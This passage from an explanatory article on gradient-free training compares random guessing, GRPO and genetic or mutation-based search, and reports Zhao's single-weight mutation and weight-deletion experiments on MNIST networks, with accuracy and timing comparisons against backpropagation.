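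The other reason is that scores can guide the search. Suppose the score had a single peak along each of the 13 numbers, and changing one number never moved the peaks for the others. Comparing the scores of two neighbouring values would show which side the peak is on and rule out half of the range. Sixteen such comparisons, each taking two evaluations, would find the best of the 65,536 values for one number, so 416 evaluations would find the exact optimum for all 13. Real rewards are noisy and the numbers interact, so a real search needs more evaluations.

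Morris and colleagues used GRPO, which calculates gradients. They made three passes over about 7,500 problems with four answers to each, or about 90,000 answers, compared with a million for RandOpt's 5,000 guesses on 200 questions. The GRPO experiment shows that a good setting exists in a 13-dimensional slice and that gradients can find it, but not how many guesses would have found one.

### Random mutation from scratch

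When the search starts from random weights, guessing has worked only on very simple tasks, such as the benchmarks of the 1990s and some reinforcement learning tasks that Oller and colleagues studied in 2020. Random mutation is more practical because it keeps the improvements it has already found. According to Qiu and colleagues, a genetic algorithm that used only mutations had trained networks of up to about four million parameters by 2017.

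Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, used the simplest version. The program picks one weight at random and changes it by a random amount between −0.01 and 0.01. It keeps the change if the loss has not risen and the weight is still between −0.1 and 0.1, and otherwise undoes it. This local search makes progress because a tiny change to one weight lowers the loss whenever it has the right sign, which is about half of the time at first. Changing one weight does not affect the signals in earlier layers, so the program can store those signals and recalculate only the rest.

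The networks had 256 units in each hidden layer and learned to classify all 60,000 MNIST training images.

| Layers | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 335,000 | 98.3% |
| 8 | 532,000 | 98.1% |
| 11 | 730,000 | 97.8% |
| 21 | 1,390,000 | 97.0% |

Backpropagation reached 98.2 per cent with the five-layer network. The mutation run for that network took about 2.5 million trials and 2.5 hours, compared with 23 minutes for backpropagation on similar hardware. Even after twice as many trials, each weight had changed fewer than three times on average, and in the 21-layer network there was less than one change for every two weights. With an unusual bell-shaped unit, mutation reached 98.2 per cent and backpropagation 97.6.

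Zhao also trained networks only by setting weights to zero, keeping each change if it did not raise the loss. Five-layer networks with larger random starting weights still learned to classify every training image correctly, and a network with 256 units per layer kept only about a third of its weights. A variant that mixed deletions with ordinary mutations cut the five-layer network from 334,336 weights to about 1,100, and its accuracy stayed above 95.5 per cent.

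The time comparison is biased in favor of mutation because both methods used all 60,000 images for every step, which is a slow way to run gradient descent. Minibatches would have greatly shortened gradient descent's 23 minutes. They help mutation less, because it must detect whether a tiny change to one weight lowered the loss, and noise in a small batch can easily hide the effect. Zhao also trained a small transformer on the digits and on a collection of Shakespeare's text, but presents the language experiment only as a proof of principle.
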